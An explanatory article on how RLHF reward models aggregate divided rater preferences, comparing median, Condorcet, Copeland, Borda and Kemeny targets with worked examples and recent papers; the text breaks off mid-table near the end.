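# Median and Condorcet-winner targets for training AI on divided rater preferences

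## How raters' comparisons become a training signal, and what a Condorcet winner is

Developers train AI language models partly on the judgments of raters (also called annotators or labelers) about which answer is better. Raters often disagree, and the disagreement can follow group lines. For example, one group may want frank medical advice while another wants every answer to open with a warning. Median and Condorcet-winner targets are proposals for what a model should learn in that situation. The Condorcet winner is the answer that a majority prefers to each of the other answers when they are compared two at a time. When the answers lie along a single scale, it is normally the answer that suits the median rater, the one in the middle of that scale. Both ideas come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

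The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. It is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that developers also train models to imitate good example answers and run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. But no program can check whether an answer is tactful or suitably cautious, and the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

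### From a comparison to a score

In RLHF, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Some developers ask raters to rank more than two answers at a time. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They then split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons.

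No team of raters could keep up with the number of answers a model produces during training, so the developer builds a stand-in. This is the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to fit it goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their model gives every answer a hidden strength, and the chance that an answer wins a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, and the chance depends only on the gap between the scores:

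P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one is higher by 1, that answer has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

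Training then adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as likely as possible. For one comparison, with y⁺ the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater turned down, the Bradley–Terry loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and the developer minimises its average over the whole dataset. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Being wrong by a given margin costs more than being right by the same margin saves.

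In the last step the developer tunes the language model itself. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The quantity to maximise is not the bare score, though. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the InstructGPT team kept it:

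maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The average runs over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the model itself produces. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the weight as 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing into one kind of answer and to keep it close to the sort of text that the reward model saw in training.

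### Where the disagreement goes

These formulas don't identify individual raters. Each answer gets one score even when raters disagree about it, so some step has to resolve the disagreement. This can happen in two places.

One step is merging the labels when several raters have judged the same pair. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this separately, between collecting judgments and fitting the reward model, and points out that the developer can pass on either a plain verdict or a percentage. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, for which they collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other. They kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise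 averaged and rounded them. If three raters call the first answer better and two call the second much better, this method discards the two dissenting judgments. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among raters and credit part of it to this filtering, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the raters originally disagreed.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) stores the majority's choice together with its share of the vote, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Many prominent developers instead deliberately keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a model to these labels then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority labels under-represented some sociodemographic groups of raters.

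Aggregation also happens when the reward model is fitted, even if no two raters ever see the same pair. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had a single labeler, for cost reasons, so there was little to merge. Yet labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, and one set of scores had to represent them all. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes fitting a single score to conflicting judgments as a form of aggregation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this aggregation opaque or flawed, because the method assumes that one true reward underlies everyone's choices and treats their differences as noise. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as signal. In the ideal case, though, the fit follows a definite rule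 and ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often raters prefer an answer, on average, to the others in the comparison.

Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer one answer and 48 the other, with no third answer possible. If all 100 labels go into the Bradley–Terry loss, it is lowest when σ of the reward gap equals 0.52, which is a gap of 0.08. If the developer first merges the labels into a majority verdict, the data contain one win and no losses, exactly as they would after a vote of 100 to 0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Even when all the labels are kept, tuning can exaggerate the small majority. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to normalisation. If the two answers start out equally likely, the tuned model gives them in the ratio 52 to 48 with β = 1, and about 55 to 1 with β = 0.02. Halpern and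 colleagues warn that differences that look minor in the reward model can grow large once a language model optimises against it.

### Ideal points, medians and majorities

Social choice theory starts from the raters' preferences instead of the scores. It treats the possible answers to a prompt as points in a space, with similar answers close together. A rater's ideal point is the position the rater likes best, and answers further from it are worse for that rater. Preferences are single-peaked if the space is a single line and every rater likes answers less the further they lie from the rater's ideal point on either side, even if the decline is steeper on one side than the other. The median rater is the one whose ideal point has no more than half the pool's weight on either side, where the pool is everyone whose judgments are used in the training run.

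A Condorcet winner needs no line and no distances, only head-to-head votes. In the notation of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), an answer y* is a Condorcet winner if P(y* ≻ y) > 0.5 for every other answer y, where P(y* ≻ y) is the share of raters who prefer y* to y. There may be no such answer. Take three raters and three answers:

- Rater 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Rater 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
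- Rater 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each comparison is decided by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, in which every answer loses to another even though each rater is consistent. The cycle can also occur with more than three people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the three raters with three types of rater and finds the same cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population.

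These preferences are not single-peaked under any ordering of the answers. When preferences over three answers are single-peaked, no rater ranks the middle answer last, because a rater who likes one end best likes the other end least. Here each answer is some rater's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle.

A reward model cannot reproduce a majority cycle either. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C, even if a majority preferred C to A. Which majority's preference the scores contradict can depend on which pairs the developer collected, a weakness of ordinary RLHF that *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* singles out. Voting rules designed to handle cycles can also disagree. Conitzer and colleagues construct an electorate of 23 voters with a majority cycle among three options, and three well-known rules pick three different winners.

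### Two pools of raters

Suppose 100 raters are judging how cautious a model should be when someone asks about a medicine. The scale runs from 0, where the model simply answers, to 10, where it declines and sends the person to a doctor. Each rater has an ideal point on the scale and prefers whichever of two answers is closer to it. Here are two ways the raters might divide.

| | Raters at 2 | Raters at 5 | Raters at 8 | Mean | Median |
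|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 45 | 10 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Pool B | 52 | 0 | 48 | 4.88 | 2 |

In Pool A, the answer at 5 is the Condorcet winner. It beats the answer at 2 by 55 to 45, with votes from the ten raters in the middle and the 45 at 8, and it beats the answer at 8 by the same margin. In Pool B, the Condorcet winner is the answer at 2. It beats every more cautious answer by 52 to 48 and every less cautious one by 100 to 0, since the raters at 8 also prefer it to those. The pools' means differ by 0.12 and their medians by 3.

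People disagree about which point, if any, the developer should train toward. A supporter of the majority target would choose 5 for Pool A and 2 for Pool B, because no other answer could win a vote against them. A supporter of averaging would choose the answer with the highest average satisfaction, which in Pool B is 4.88 if a rater's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. A third camp would have the model give different answers at different times, in proportions that no other mix beats in expected head-to-head votes. This is possible because a language model is already a probability distribution over answers, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) stresses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two further options, letting a randomly drawn rater decide and maximising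 average welfare subject to a cap on the harm to any person or group. Ouyang and colleagues, who think it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once, suggest separate models for groups with different values.

Each of these leaves someone with less than they wanted. Under the majority target in Pool B, 48 of the 100 raters get a model six points away from where they would have put it, and they need a reason to accept that other than having lost by four votes. Coyne's answer depends on the raters' role. If their job is to extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, the losing side has misread the instructions, and the developer may overrule anyone. If their job is to supply evidence, a majority can be good evidence about a matter of fact, but on a question of community standards the finding is the 52–48 split, which is lost if only the winning side is recorded.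 Majority rule itself applies only if the raters have some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public to whom the developer has agreed to defer. The InstructGPT contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who had passed a screening test, were not such a sample.

For a pool that does qualify, Coyne calls majority rule the default way to settle disagreements. Coyne adds that many people think it gives even the outvoted a reason to comply, though some philosophers doubt this. The reason is strongest when there are many votes on many issues, because those who lose one can expect to win others. If the 48 raters at 8 also lose on tone, length and when to refuse, they can't expect that.

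## The case for training toward the median or majority choice

A weakness of majority voting is that majorities can contradict one another. The economist Duncan Black was looking for a way around this in the 1940s, and according to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, the solution came to him suddenly. Majority cycles disappear if every voter has single-peaked preferences on the same scale. Black's 1948 paper concerned committees voting on motions, and Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as an example of a question that fits this condition. How cautious a model should be about medicines is arguably another.

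### Black's median voter theorem

Black proved that under this condition the median voter's favourite option beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. To prove this for raters, suppose the number of raters, n, is odd, and let m be the median rater's ideal point.

1. Pick any rival answer y to the right of m.
2. Take a rater whose ideal point is at m or to the left of it. Going right from that ideal point, the rater reaches m before y. Single-peaked preferences fall off in that direction, so the rater prefers m to y.
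3. The median rater and everyone on the far side of m from y are in this position. They number at least (n + 1)/2, which is more than half, so m beats y.
4. If y is to the left of m, the same steps work with left and right swapped.

So m is a Condorcet winner. It is the only one, because two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other. The proof holds however the raters on y's side vote, and however steeply anyone's liking falls off with distance, but it requires a single scale. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension.

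With an even number of raters, the two in the middle may have different ideal points. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that every answer between those two points is then unbeaten, but there is no Condorcet winner. Pool A has 100 raters, but the theorem still applies because the 50th and 51st both have their ideal point at 5. For example, if the rival answer is at 6, the 45 raters at 2 and the ten at 5 prefer 5, and the 45 at 8 prefer 6. Every other answer on the scale from 0 to 10 also loses to 5 by 55 to 45. If the raters at 8 hated excessive caution so much that they preferred 5 to 10, 5's majority over 10 would be even larger.

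A model won't always produce an answer at exactly 5. Miller shows that if each rater's liking falls off equally on both sides of their ideal point, a majority prefers whichever of two answers is closer to the median rater's ideal point. Raters on each side of the midpoint between the two answers prefer the answer on their side, and the side with the median rater has the majority. Suppose the model offers Pool A only answers at 1, 4 and 7. The answer at 4 is nearest to 5, and it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. Without symmetry, the nearest answer can lose. If the ten middle raters minded too little caution more than too much, they might prefer 7 to 4, and then 7 would win by the same margin. With symmetry, the majority's whole ranking is the same as the median rater's, so one set of reward scores can represent it.

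The median also minimizes the total distance to the raters' ideal points, which is a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on voting. Moving the target one step from the median in either direction puts at least half the raters one step further away and brings each of the others at most one step closer, so the total can't fall. In Pool A the total is 270 at the median and 280 at 4. In Pool B it is 288 at the median of 2 and about 300 at the mean of 4.88.

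A developer who wants to maximise average satisfaction should therefore choose the median too, provided that dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance. A small departure from proportionality can reverse that choice. In Pool B, the median leaves 48 raters six points away, while the mean leaves all 100 about three points away. The mean is therefore better if a six-point miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a three-point miss.

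### Why a majority should decide

If the developer trains toward an answer other than the Condorcet winner, more than half of the raters would vote to replace that answer with the Condorcet winner. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist, make the case for using the method in American elections. They argue that only a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, where there is one, respects the will of the majority in every case.

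They also argue that it produces compromises. In their main example, 45% of voters rank Red first, 30% rank Blue first and 25% rank Purple first, but Purple beats each rival head to head because everyone else ranks it second. In Pool A, the answer at 5 wins in the same way. The argument doesn't apply to Pool B, where the winning answer is one bloc's favourite.

Another of their arguments applies directly to reward models. They say that if the real choice is between two options, voters' opinions of a third shouldn't affect the outcome. Borda scores, which ordinary reward-model training follows in the ideal case, can violate this principle. In Pool B, 52 raters prefer the answer at 2 to the answer at 8. If we add an answer at 9, which every rater ranks below 8, the answer at 2 still wins 52% of its comparisons. The answer at 8 wins 48% of its comparisons with 2 and all of its comparisons with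 9, an average of 74%, so it moves into first place even though no rater has changed their mind about 2 and 8.

Foley and Maskin concede that Borda scores satisfy a weaker version of the requirement and take some account of how strongly voters feel. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether strength of feeling can be compared between people. A rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal how much the rater cares, and two raters who both tick "much better" may not mean the same thing by it. A head-to-head count avoids the comparison by giving each rater one vote. It also removes a temptation to exaggerate. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, covers Moulin's theorem, which implies that median-type rules give raters with single-peaked preferences no reason to misreport them. But a head-to-head count also lets 52 raters who barely care outvote 48 who care a great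 deal.

May's theorem (1952) also provides a formal argument for equal votes. It shows that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that ignores who cast which vote, favours neither option, and responds when voters change sides. *Equitable Voting Rules* (2019) weakens the first condition, requiring only that voters have equal roles, and finds that many more rules then qualify, including some that let a tiny fraction of voters decide the outcome.

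Treating raters equally isn't enough to justify majority rule. Suppose nine raters are split into three panels of three, and an answer wins if most raters on at least two panels choose it. Every rater has the same role, but four raters, two on each of two panels, can outvote the other five. To justify majority rule, the developer must also believe that only the number of raters on each side should matter, not who they are. That is easy to accept when raters are interchangeable but harder when they form blocs.

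### What the raters are there to do

All of this assumes that the raters have the authority to decide, which is only one of Coyne's three models of their role. The models also call for different recruitment and checks. The table below gives the evidence model two rows, one for facts and one for a community's views.

| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | What a majority label is worth |
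|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels | Usually enough, since dissent is noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Measure agreement among raters | Usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check fits | Misleading, since the percentage is the finding |
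| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check fits | Decisive, if majority rule is fair in this case |

A developer can't change its model of the raters' role after collecting the data. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to screen out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The majority choice among the remaining labelers is a reasonable guide to what OpenAI wanted, but it can't also count as a decision by the public, because the screening removed people who might have voted the other way. Coyne considers any mixture of the extension and authority models inconsistent for this reason.

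Coyne would instead choose a model of the raters' role for each kind of question. Designers may simply decide questions of tone. Raters provide evidence about whether a dosage is correct. A representative group should have authority over whether an AI takes a stance on a political controversy. The medicine example contains more than one kind of question. Whether a drug is dangerous with alcohol is a matter of fact, but reasonable people may go on disagreeing about how many warnings an adult should have to read. The median voter argument applies only to the question about warnings.

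### Majorities as evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet published a separate argument for majority choice on questions of fact in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. With raters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

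The weak point of the jury theorem's case for majority choice is its assumption that raters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Raters read the same two answers under the same instructions, so a fluent falsehood can fool most of them at once. Even if raters do err independently, when each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem also gives no particular reason to count votes equally. If some raters are more competent than others, the most accurate rule generally gives them more weight.

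The median has its own jury theorem, for voters who grade on a scale. The median grade tends toward the true one if voters grade independently, with the same probabilities, and their bias is smaller than their chance of grading correctly. Bias here means the gap between the chance of grading too high and the chance of grading too low. Suppose each rater's chances matched the shares in Pool A: 45% for 2, 10% for 5 and 45% for 8. If the true value is 5, the bias is zero, so the condition holds. If the true value is 2, the bias is 55% and the chance of grading correctly is only 45%, so the condition fails. The votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the median is the right estimate.

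Black's theorem doesn't assume that voters are competent because it doesn't assume that there is a correct answer, and Black rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. The theorem shows that no other answer could beat the median in a majority vote. That is a reason to adopt the median when people want different things and have agreed to settle the matter by voting, but it is not a reason to think the median is true. A developer who defends a majority label therefore has to say whether the raters were answering a question with a correct answer or expressing what they wanted, and can't cite the accuracy of juries to justify settling a conflict of values by majority.

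### Raters who always lose

Coyne's argument that losers should comply depends partly on their having other chances to win. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, describe a case where they have none. A jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters votes repeatedly on white supremacy. Every vote counts equally, but the white voters always win.

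The stakes for raters are usually far lower, but the arithmetic is similar. If 101 raters picked sides at random on each prompt, every rater would be on the winning side about 54% of the time. If instead the 52 and the 48 in Pool B disagree in the same way on every prompt, the 48 lose every time, even though the average success rate is nearly the same, at 52%.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong here. Abizadeh (2021) argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of a permanent minority have less power than other voters, because power includes having numbers on one's side. On this view, equality can require unequal procedures, such as federalism. Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter had switched sides while everyone else voted as before, that voter would have lost too. Individual power differs only if one assumes that whatever made this voter switch also made the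 other white voters switch.

Their reply seems right about individual votes, but it isn't enough to defend the majority target. A minority can have equal voting power and still object that it never gets what it wants, or that the resulting policies oppress it.

A defender of the target could answer that the same bloc may not lose on every issue, since raters who lose on medical caution may win on tone or length. A developer who keeps rater identities can check this by counting how often each rater is on the losing side. The developer could also limit what the majority decides, since Coyne allows that even legitimate authority needn't be unlimited. A third option is to give a minority bloc extra weight, which Coyne says the authority model may recommend. But that gives up the argument from equal votes, at least in May's sense.

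Another reply is that majority rule need not mean pairwise majority preference. May's theorem and Condorcet's jury theorem are both about two options, so they leave open how to extend majority rule to three or more. One could take it to mean majority consent and use approval voting, which chooses the answer that the most raters find acceptable. Suppose every rater in Pool B accepts any answer within four points of their ideal point. Then all 100 accept the answer at 5, and only 52 accept the answer at 2. But if they accept only answers within two points, no answer gets more than 52 approvals, and the same 48 can lose again. The developer would also have to ask raters which answers they find acceptable, because choices between pairs of answers don't reveal this. Training toward 5 also means giving up the Condorcet winner, since 52 raters still prefer 2 to 5.

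## How a reward model is made to follow majorities

A developer who wants the Condorcet winner needs a reward model that ranks it first, but ordinary training doesn't always produce one. In Pool B, adding an answer at 9 put the answer at 8 ahead of the winner at 2. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the labels, searching directly for scores that agree with the majorities, or replacing the loss.

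### Voting before fitting

The simplest method is to take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train on the results. The loss is still Bradley–Terry, but each pair now supplies a single comparison:

minimise the sum of −log σ( r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ) ) over all pairs where a majority prefers yᵢ to yⱼ

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this Copeland RLHF and prove that the resulting scores rank answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote, as the Copeland rule does. The proof is short if each answer to a prompt can have any score, the raters judge every pair, and no vote is tied.

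1. At the lowest loss, a tiny change to one answer's score makes no difference to the loss.
2. For answer yᵢ, this means that the sum of σ( r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ) ) over all the other answers equals the number of contests that yᵢ won. The scores therefore predict the right number of wins for every answer.
3. Add half a win to both sides for each answer's contest with itself. The predicted number of wins is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher score.

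A Condorcet winner wins every pairwise contest, so it ranks first. No finite score is optimal for it, because its σ terms would have to sum to the number of opponents and each term is below 1. A small penalty on the squared scores keeps them finite without changing the order.

In Pool B, the answer at 2 wins two contests, the answer at 8 wins one and the answer at 9 wins none, so 2 returns to first place. If the majority preferences contain no cycle, the scores reproduce the majority's whole ranking, which is called pairwise majority consistency. The scores also respect unanimity. If every rater prefers A to B, A scores higher because it wins every contest that B wins, plus the one between them. In a three-way majority cycle, each answer wins once, so all three get the same score.

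It is unclear how common majority labels are. Xiao and colleagues treat one rater per pair as the norm, based on OpenAI's descriptions of its labelling, while Halpern and colleagues describe majority labels as widespread. Neither paper estimates the share of models trained each way.

### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why ordinary reward-model training works well in practice even though, in theory, it violates several basic requirements of social choice. When exactly one rater judges each pair, that rater's label is also the majority label, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. They prove that it then ranks a Condorcet winner first and satisfies pairwise majority consistency. They call this "largely incidental", since developers use one rater per pair to save money.

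The theorem concerns the majorities in the recorded labels, which may not be the majorities in the rater pool. A single label comes from a randomly drawn rater, so in a pool split 52–48 it matches the majority only 52% of the time. If a developer draws a different rater from Pool B for each pair among the answers at 2, 8 and 9, only the two comparisons involving 2 are uncertain, because all raters prefer 8 to 9.

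| Labels collected | Chance | Answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 beats 8 and 9 | 27% | 2 |
| 8 beats 2 and 9 | 48% | 8 |
| 2 beats 8, 8 beats 9, 9 beats 2 | 25% | Three-way tie |

The pool's Condorcet winner, the answer at 2, comes first without a tie only about a quarter of the time, and the answer at 8 does so almost twice as often. If one rater judges all three pairs, as when InstructGPT's labelers ranked several answers at once, there are no cycles, but the answer at 2 still comes first only 52% of the time.

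Collecting more prompts doesn't solve the problem. The theorem assumes the model can give every answer its own score, but a real reward model uses the same weights for all prompts. If it trains on thousands of similar medicine questions with one label each, it can't fit every label separately, so it will tend to learn the overall shares of 52% and 48%. This is the same as training on everyone's raw votes, which produces the Borda ranking again, with 8 first.

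Collecting more votes per pair helps a reward model follow the majority, but the improvement is slow when opinion is closely divided. In a large population split 52–48, the majority of five random raters matches the population's majority 54% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 1,700 raters per pair. With a 70–30 split, five raters match the majority 84% of the time. A developer with a few votes per pair can therefore follow clear majorities fairly well, but not narrow ones.

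### Scores that have to be linear

A reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so training can't set each answer's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple version of this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each answer has a list of numerical features, such as a language model's internal representation of it, and its score is a weighted sum of those features, where training chooses only the weights.

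Many rankings then become impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives an example with three answers whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them in increasing or decreasing order, but not in any of the other four orders. In Pool A, if the only feature is the level of caution, no linear score can put the median answer at 5 above both 2 and 8. Adding the square of the caution level as a second feature makes this possible, because the score 10x − x² is highest at x = 5. Whether a model can learn the median depends on its features as well as its labels.

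Ge and colleagues prove that linear scores trained on raw votes with Bradley–Terry or a broad class of similar losses can miss the majority ranking, even if a linear score could express it and raters judge every pair equally often. The trained scores can even put B above A when every rater prefers A. Training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking if a linear score can express it (pairwise majority consistency), but it can still violate unanimous preferences. No linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest can always respect unanimity.

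They therefore propose a rule that uses the unanimous pairs too, and call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. Count each answer's majority wins, and list the pairs on which all raters agree.
2. For first place, try the answers in order of their wins. Choose the first one that some set of weights can put on top without reversing a unanimous pair.
3. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

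Each attempt solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers handle efficiently, to find weights that score the higher answer in each required pair at least one point above the lower one. Ge and colleagues prove that the final ranking places one answer above another whenever every rater does, and that it matches the majority ranking whenever a linear score can produce that ranking. It also puts an answer first if more than half of the raters rank that answer first.

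Even so, the rule can miss a Condorcet winner. Suppose D is a compromise whose features are the exact average of those of A, B and C. Three raters with linear preferences score the answers like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Every rater puts D second, and D beats each of the others by two votes to one. But a linear score for D is always the average of the scores for A, B and C, so it can't be higher than all three. The rule therefore puts an answer that loses to D in first place. D is the kind of compromise for which Foley and Maskin recommend Condorcet voting.

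*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* avoids the problem by letting each answer's score depart from the weighted sum by an amount called slack. In the example, D would get a small bonus. The method is a single linear program:

minimise the total size of all slacks, subject to score(a) − score(b) ≥ η for every required pair

Here η is a small positive margin, and each feature's weight must lie between −1 and 1. The required pairs are those where all or most raters prefer a to b. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority pairs to break them, but never a unanimous pair. It doesn't need to drop any of a Condorcet winner's victories, because no answer beats the winner, so no cycle can include it. The paper proves that the scores, including slack, put a Condorcet winner first and satisfy both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Unlike Ge and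 colleagues' rule, the method doesn't assume that each rater's preferences are linear.

But the slack exists only for answers in the training data. The weighted sum alone determines the scores of new answers, and the guarantees don't cover those scores. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty for each required pair that the weighted sum fails to separate by the margin.

The researchers tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements for groups of people discussing a question. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four statements. A separate language model turned every statement into 768 features. Each trial used 500 of these elections. The table shows how often the weighted sum, without slack, reversed a required pair.

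| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The improvement is large, but it is measured on the same pairs that the programs used to choose the weights. Three comparisons are enough to fix a ranking of four statements, so 500 elections impose at most about 1,500 independent requirements on 768 weights. A good fit under those conditions is weak evidence of how well the model would rank new statements. The table also omits Bradley–Terry trained on majority labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the linear program and how much from using majorities at all.

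### Losses that count disagreements

Another option is to keep every rater's label and change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two such losses. For a single label, let Δ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let y be +1 if the rater chose the first answer and −1 if they chose the second.

Soft Copeland loss = −y · tanh( β · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½) ) + (λ/2) · Δ²

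Soft Kemeny loss = σ( −yΔ/τ )

Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. A smaller τ or a larger β makes the loss switch more sharply between right and wrong. λ sets a small penalty that keeps the score gap finite.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. The Soft Kemeny loss approximates this rule because it is close to 0 when the scores agree with a label and close to 1 when they don't. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps growing as a mistake gets bigger. With τ = 1, if the scores rank a pair in the wrong order by 10 points, the loss is about 10 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 under Soft Kemeny.

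Suppose all 100 raters in Pool B judge every pair among the answers at 2, 8 and 9. The ranking 2, 8, 9 contradicts 96 of the 300 labels, while 8, 2, 9 contradicts 100, so the Kemeny rule puts 2 first. The rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, because if the winner were lower down, swapping it with the answer just above would contradict fewer labels without changing the order of any other pair. For the same reason, the winner still comes first if raters judge some pairs more often than others, as long as the label shares for each pair match the pool's.

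An and colleagues prove that, as τ shrinks towards zero, the scores with the lowest Soft Kemeny loss approach the best Kemeny ranking that the model can express. Their result for Soft Copeland is weaker. They show that a smoothed count of wins approaches the ordinary count for a fixed set of scores, but not that training will find scores that follow the Copeland rule. When β is very large and λ very small, the average Soft Copeland loss is twice the share of contradicted labels, minus one, so minimising it gives the Kemeny ranking instead. Both rules choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, so the difference matters mainly when there isn't.

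An and colleagues ran all their experiments as simulations with five, seven or nine answers, where each answer's score was a free parameter. They generated labels from clear rankings, near-ties and majority cycles, and from mixtures of hidden groups with different preferences. In the mixtures, Bradley–Terry often failed to choose the Condorcet winner, while Soft Kemeny always chose it. Soft Copeland chose it when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties.

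Bradley–Terry reportedly stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the labels came from a single clear ranking, which is hard to explain. If raters choose the better of two answers more often as the gap in quality grows, the Borda and Kemeny rankings should be the same, and Bradley–Terry should recover that ranking given enough data. Sampling noise or incomplete training may therefore explain part of the error.

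The Soft Kemeny loss is almost flat when the scores are wrong by a wide margin, so training barely corrects them. With τ = 1 and an error of 10 points, its slope is about 0.00005, compared with almost 1 for Bradley–Terry.

### Why training can still miss the majority

Making a reward model more flexible does not always make it follow majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for scores that are polynomials in the features, which allows squares, products and higher powers. For any fixed limit on the polynomial's degree, they construct a case where training on raw votes misses the majority ranking and reverses a unanimous preference. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and similar losses.

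Their construction needs only two features and three raters. Two raters rank the answers by the first feature and the third ranks them by the second. The model could match the majority by using the first feature as its score, but a different polynomial has a lower loss. The number of answers grows with the degree, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. So the theorem describes a model that is too small for its data and doesn't contradict the results for free scores.

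A smaller example from the same paper explains how the failure happens. It has one rater, three answers and linear scores, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. With specific numbers filled in, the rater's own weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 1:

| Answer | Features | Rater's score | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
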